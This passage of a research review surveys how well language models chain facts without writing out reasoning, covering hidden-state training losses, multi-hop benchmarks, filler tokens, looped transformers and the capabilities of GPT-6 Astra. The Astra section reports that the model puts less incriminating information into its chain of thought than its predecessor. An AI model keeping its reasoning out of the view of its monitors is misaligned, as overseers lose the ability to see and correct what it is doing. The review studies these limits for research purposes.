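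Shi's remedy is to train that hidden state directly. Let s be the person, o the new country, and d(s) a description such as "the country of citizenship of Yulia Lipnitskaya". The hidden state at the end of this description, after layer t of the model in training, is h_t(d(s)). The target, e_t(o), is the original model's hidden state for o after the same layer when it reads "This is about o". The added term measures the distance between them:

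L_read = ‖h_t(d(s)) − e_t(o)‖² ÷ ‖e_t(o)‖²

The full loss is

L = L_LM + w(L_read + L_keep)

L_LM is the ordinary next-token loss on sentences that state the new fact. L_keep measures the same distance for other people, using their original hidden states as targets, so that the model doesn't start treating everyone as Latvian. Shi set the weight w to 3 and chose t as the layer by which the model has mostly finished reading the bridge entity for the second hop (layer 24 in Qwen2.5-7B and layer 18 of 32 in Llama-3-8B). The training data contains no two-hop questions.

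With this loss, Qwen2.5 answered 71% of the 213 questions correctly, compared with 30% after plain fine-tuning and 54% for the original model on its own facts. The scoring is slightly more lenient than in the patching results, because a question counts as correct if the model gets either of two wordings right. The method also has side effects, though smaller ones than plain fine-tuning. Of the questions about other subjects of the same relation that the model had previously answered correctly, it still got only 66% right, compared with 42% after plain fine-tuning.

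Shi then varied the target and kept everything else fixed. Across three models, accuracy was 62% to 71% with the original target. It was 22% to 23% when the target was the vector that makes the model output "Latvia", and 25% to 27% when it was the vector for "Latvia" as an input token. This supports and refines the idea from Balesni and colleagues that a bridge learned as an output doesn't work as an input. The second hop needs the state that the network reaches after several layers of processing the word. Neither of the penalties they tried targeted that state, so the penalties might have failed even if they had carried over to new questions.

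Shi ran the same comparison on Balesni and colleagues' semi-synthetic test, with 1,380 two-hop questions:

| Two-hop accuracy without CoT | Llama-3-8B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 8% | 9% |
| Plain fine-tuning | 17% | 11% |
| With the input-vector penalty | 17% | 11% |
| With the logit-lens penalty | 22% | 20% |
| With Shi's loss | 49% | 41% |
| Ceiling: second fact alone | 67% | 66% |

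Llama gets 8% right before fine-tuning. Shi's method raises that by 41 percentage points out of a possible 59, while plain fine-tuning raises it by 9.

Shi describes this as lifting the two-hop curse, but the test covers only cases in which the model already knows the bridge entity. It doesn't cover cases in which both facts are invented, where Balesni and colleagues found accuracy at chance. In those cases, the current method's target would contain little useful information, because it comes from the original model. Before fine-tuning, "This is about Hay" produces a hidden state that may relate to dried grass, but not to a person born in Showing.

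## How many hops models manage without writing steps

Models combine facts they learned in pretraining more readily than invented ones, but their success depends heavily on the bridge entity. In November 2024 Yang and colleagues tested 41 models on SOCRATES, the set of 7,232 two-hop questions left after they searched public documents for shortcuts. The best models answered more than 80% of the questions correctly when the bridge was a country, but about 6% when it was a year.

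These percentages measure what Yang and colleagues call latent composability, which is the share of questions a model answers correctly out of those for which it can state both single facts. They excluded questions that the model also got right from a truncated prompt like those of Biran and colleagues, as well as answers in which the model wrote out the bridge entity or listed several candidates. Apart from these exclusions, latent composability equals 100% minus the compositionality gap.

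Overall, Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 8.4% and GPT-4o 7.6%, but these averages mostly reflect the hardest kind of question, in which the bridge is a year. There are 6,975 of these questions and only 166 with a country as the bridge, because people and places linked through a country so often appear in the same documents.

Yang and colleagues speculate that models do well with countries because pretraining text often presents facts about a country together or already combined. This fits the later experiments on small models, which could use a fact as a second hop only if it had already appeared in that role in training. Writers often mention "the country's national anthem" without naming the country, but hardly anyone refers to the Nobel laureate of a person's birth year. A country is also easier to guess from a name than a year is. Yang and colleagues removed obvious cases, such as the University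 of Washington, but a surname may still be a clue. That would make the first hop easier, but the model would still have to get from the country to its anthem.

GPT-4o's score rose from 7.6% to 92.8% when it could write out its steps, so it could usually combine these facts in text. Without written steps, larger models did only slightly better than smaller ones from the same family.

A few of the successes are hard to explain by memorisation. The training text of OLMo 7B, an open model, is public and in training order, so Yang and colleagues could confirm that the first and last items never appeared in the same training sequence. Of the 110 questions for which OLMo could recall both facts at some stage of training and did not seem to be guessing, it answered 13 correctly at some stage. In 12 of those cases, it had learned the single facts first.

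### From two hops to four

Yang and colleagues didn't test chains longer than two hops, because two-hop accuracy was already so low that three hops might have produced no successes. Greenblatt tested longer chains on models available at the end of 2025. His questions typically start with a fact whose answer is a whole number, such as an element's atomic number or someone's age at death. The next hop uses that number to identify something unrelated, such as the US state that joined the union in that position.

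One three-hop question asks for the birth year of the man who won the Best Actor Oscar for a film released in (1900 + Michael Faraday's age at death). Faraday died at 75, Jack Nicholson won for a 1975 film, and he was born in 1937. Greenblatt's safeguards against guessing also apply to the intermediate steps.

| Accuracy without CoT | Two hops | Three hops |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 9.7% | 3.9% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 31% | 7% |
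| Gemini 3 Pro | 60% | 34% |

Many of these questions use a year to find a prizewinner, a kind of step that the best models of 2024 failed at. On four-hop questions, every model scored at or near chance. If each extra hop succeeded 60% of the time, Gemini 3 Pro would get 36% on three hops, close to its actual score, and about 22% on four. The near-chance result therefore looks more like a limit on the number of hops than a steady loss of accuracy with each one, though the four-hop questions may also involve harder facts.

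The Gemini figures are less certain, because Google provides no way to turn off that model's reasoning. Greenblatt supplied the beginning of the model's answer so that it would go straight to the result, and marked any response that included reasoning as wrong. He sees a small chance that the model sometimes reasoned without the service reporting it, which would inflate the scores. The unusual format could also have lowered them. Scores also depend on which facts are tested. On a subset of better-known facts, Opus 4 scored 52%, up from 31%, while Gemini 3 Pro scored 53%, down from 60%.

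Much of the difficulty seems to come from retrieving facts from memory. When Greenblatt added a table of the possible answers for each hop to the prompt and repeated the material, Claude Opus 4.5 made no errors on two-hop or three-hop questions and got more than 75% of four-hop questions right.

Models also do worse when one lookup depends on the result of another. In January 2023 the researcher Leo Gao predicted that models would continue to struggle to combine facts without CoT. He proposed a test question, the sum of uranium's atomic number and Euler's age at death, which Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro later got right in all 128 attempts. A model can look up those two numbers in parallel. Gemini 3 Pro answered 89% of similar sums correctly, but its accuracy was 36% when it also had to name the element whose atomic number equaled the sum.

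### Filler tokens

The scores in the table for Gemini 3 Pro and Opus 4 include help from filler tokens, which are irrelevant tokens placed after the question, in this case the numbers from 1 to 300. Greenblatt found that filler tokens raised Gemini 3 Pro's score from 46% to 60% on two hops and from 18% to 34% on three, and Opus 4's from 17% to 31% on two. Repeating the question several times worked about as well.

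Each filler token gives the model another position at which every layer runs. It doesn't make the network deeper, so the order of the layers still limits how many hops the model can make.

Brauer, Verdun and Marks (2026), in *Reading Between the Dots*, examined what two large open models, DeepSeek V3 and Kimi K2, do at these positions. In one task, the models had to add the atomic numbers of tungsten and carbon. Using the logit lens, they found the first number at the early filler tokens, the second at later ones, and the sum in the last layers just before the answer. When DeepSeek got the answer wrong, both numbers still appeared but the sum did not.

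They then used patching to test whether the model relies on this information. On questions that add a given number to one recalled fact, they replaced what later tokens could read from 100 filler dots with the equivalent from another question. DeepSeek then gave the other question's answer in 13% of cases, and overall, that answer rose sharply in the model's ranking.

Filler also helped on a two-hop task, raising DeepSeek's accuracy from 61% to 70% on questions that ask, for example, for the last letter of the capital of the Indian state of Haryana. On a separate algebra task, Brauer and colleagues found that the computation at the filler positions looked more like an ordinary forward pass spread over more positions than like a written derivation. If that holds for trivia too, many no-CoT failures may come from unreliable retrieval, since extra positions help without adding layers.

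### GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026. That month, the researcher Rohan Subramani compared it with an earlier OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, on 24 prompts, most of them multi-hop questions. He told both models to give the answer as their first token and ran each prompt at least 20 times, for 540 samples per model. OpenAI's interface reported no reasoning tokens in any sample. Astra did at least as well as Sol on every prompt.

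Subramani wrote many of the questions himself, which makes it unlikely that Astra had seen them in training. The most useful one comes in four lengths. In its longest form, it asks for an element whose atomic number equals the number of letters in an inventor's surname. The inventor is the one whose name is on the airport of a certain capital, which is the farthest downstream on the longest river through Albert Einstein's birth city. The model has to work through six steps:

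1. Einstein's birth city is Ulm.
2. The longest river through Ulm is the Danube.
3. The farthest-downstream national capital on the Danube is Belgrade.
4. Belgrade's airport bears the name of Nikola Tesla.
5. "Tesla" has five letters.
6. The element with atomic number 5 is boron.

The shorter versions start partway down this list.

| Starting point | Steps left | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-5.6 Sol | Samples per model |
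|---|---|---|---|---|
| Belgrade | 3 | 100% | 30% | 20 |
| The Danube | 4 | 70% | 0% | 50 |
| Ulm | 5 | 62% | 4% | 50 |
| Einstein | 6 | 20% | 0% | 20 |

Astra scored 42 percentage points lower when it had to retrieve Einstein's birthplace, a well-known fact. This suggests that the length of the chain matters as well as the obscurity of the facts. Based on all his prompts, Subramani estimates Astra's limit at roughly four to five hops when at least one requires a fairly rare fact, and Sol's at two to three.

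The percentages are less precise than they look. Most surnames have between four and ten letters, so a model guessing within that range would answer boron perhaps one time in seven. Astra's four correct answers out of 20 on the longest version could therefore be luck, but luck can't explain the gap between the two models on the shorter versions. Repeated samples of one question are also weak evidence about other questions, and Subramani describes his comparison as unsystematic.

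Broader tests support this. Ward, Gould and Woodruff, in *Estimating No-CoT Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, measure how long people need for tasks that a model completes with a 50% success rate without CoT. This horizon had doubled roughly every year since 2019, reaching about three minutes with GPT-5.5. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra’s no-CoT Time Horizon* puts Astra's at probably 15 to 40 minutes, and the UK's AI Security Institute estimated 30 minutes on mathematics alone. The 15-to-40-minute estimate assumes that Astra would fail ten hypothetical sets of longer tasks. Without that assumption, the calculation gives 2.5 hours. A long horizon also doesn't necessarily mean that a model can manage many hops. Subramani estimates that a person who knew the relevant facts would need less than two minutes to answer the trivia questions that Astra fails.

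### Looping or general capability

Astra's design may explain part of the jump. Shortly before the release, The Information reported that Astra uses recurrent depth, which makes it a looped transformer. According to Fortune (2026), OpenAI researchers accused The Information of causing undue alarm and said the company had limited the looping. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, said the depth of Astra's computation was within a factor of two of GPT-4's. Gizmodo noted that he did not deny the use of recurrent depth. *How concerned should we be about Astra's recurrent architecture?* infers from his statement that Astra probably runs its layers three or four times.

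Subramani suspects that looping helps even if it adds little depth. A 20-layer network that runs twice is as deep as an ordinary 40-layer network, but every fact it stores is available in both passes, so the order of the facts across its layers matters much less. Each loop also passes whole hidden states to the next, and these can carry far more information than a single written token. With three or four loops, a model could make at least three or four lookups in any order. That is close to Subramani's estimate for Astra, but both numbers are rough.

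In a related change, Astra includes less incriminating information in its CoT than Sol does, according to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026). The Stack reports that OpenAI is confident its architectural changes did not cause this, and that the shift goes along with Astra's ability to do tasks without putting them into words first. Subramani objects that greater intelligence does not explain the extra lookups, because some specific mechanism must allow them.

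He is right that a mechanism is missing, but looping isn't the only candidate. A more capable model might store more copies of each fact or retrieve facts more reliably. Accuracy without CoT had also been rising since GPT-2, an ordinary transformer, although Astra's jump is well above that trend. Sebastian Raschka, who writes about how language models work, considers looping a minor architectural change that shouldn't get the credit for Astra's strength. Training otherwise identical models with and without loops would test this, but only a large developer could do that at this scale.

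Experiments on small models show that looping alone may not be enough. Zhang and Chen (2026), in *Latent Fact Composition under Next-Token Training*, trained transformers on two sets of 500 invented entities. The training data contained every individual fact about both sets but two-hop examples for only the first set. The test questions came from the second set, so their bridge entities had never served as bridges in training. A network that ran the same four layers twice got at most 1.2% of these questions right, and so did an ordinary eight-layer network.

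Zhang and Chen then built Baton, a family of looped models that convert the first pass's prediction of the bridge into a token embedding, the network's input vector for that entity. The second pass reads this vector. With training based only on the final answer, two of the three Baton versions answered almost every question correctly. When the second pass received the unconverted hidden state instead, accuracy stayed at or below 3%, even though the first pass still identified the right bridge at least 99.9% of the time.

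This fits Shi's finding that a bridge has to be in the form the next layers normally receive. Input vectors did not work as targets for a middle layer in Shi's experiments, but in Baton the vector enters at the first layer, where the network normally receives it.

However, Baton did much worse when trained on every token, as language models are. One of the two successful versions never got above 1%. The other peaked at 78% on average, then fell to 49% by the end of training. It retained all the single facts and usually found the bridge, but it increasingly failed on the second hop. Zhang and Chen could not identify the cause.

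Their results don't rule out Subramani's explanation. Belgrade and the Danube have surely served as bridges many times in Astra's training text, whereas the bridges in these tests had never done so. For each fact in the first set, the training data also contained only two examples of two-hop questions. Zhang and Chen point out that Kohli and colleagues (2026) got a plain looped model to answer questions of this kind with about seven examples per fact, and they acknowledge that more examples might have helped their own plain looped model too. So looping may well help a model chain familiar facts, but it is less likely to help with facts that appeared only on their own in its training data.
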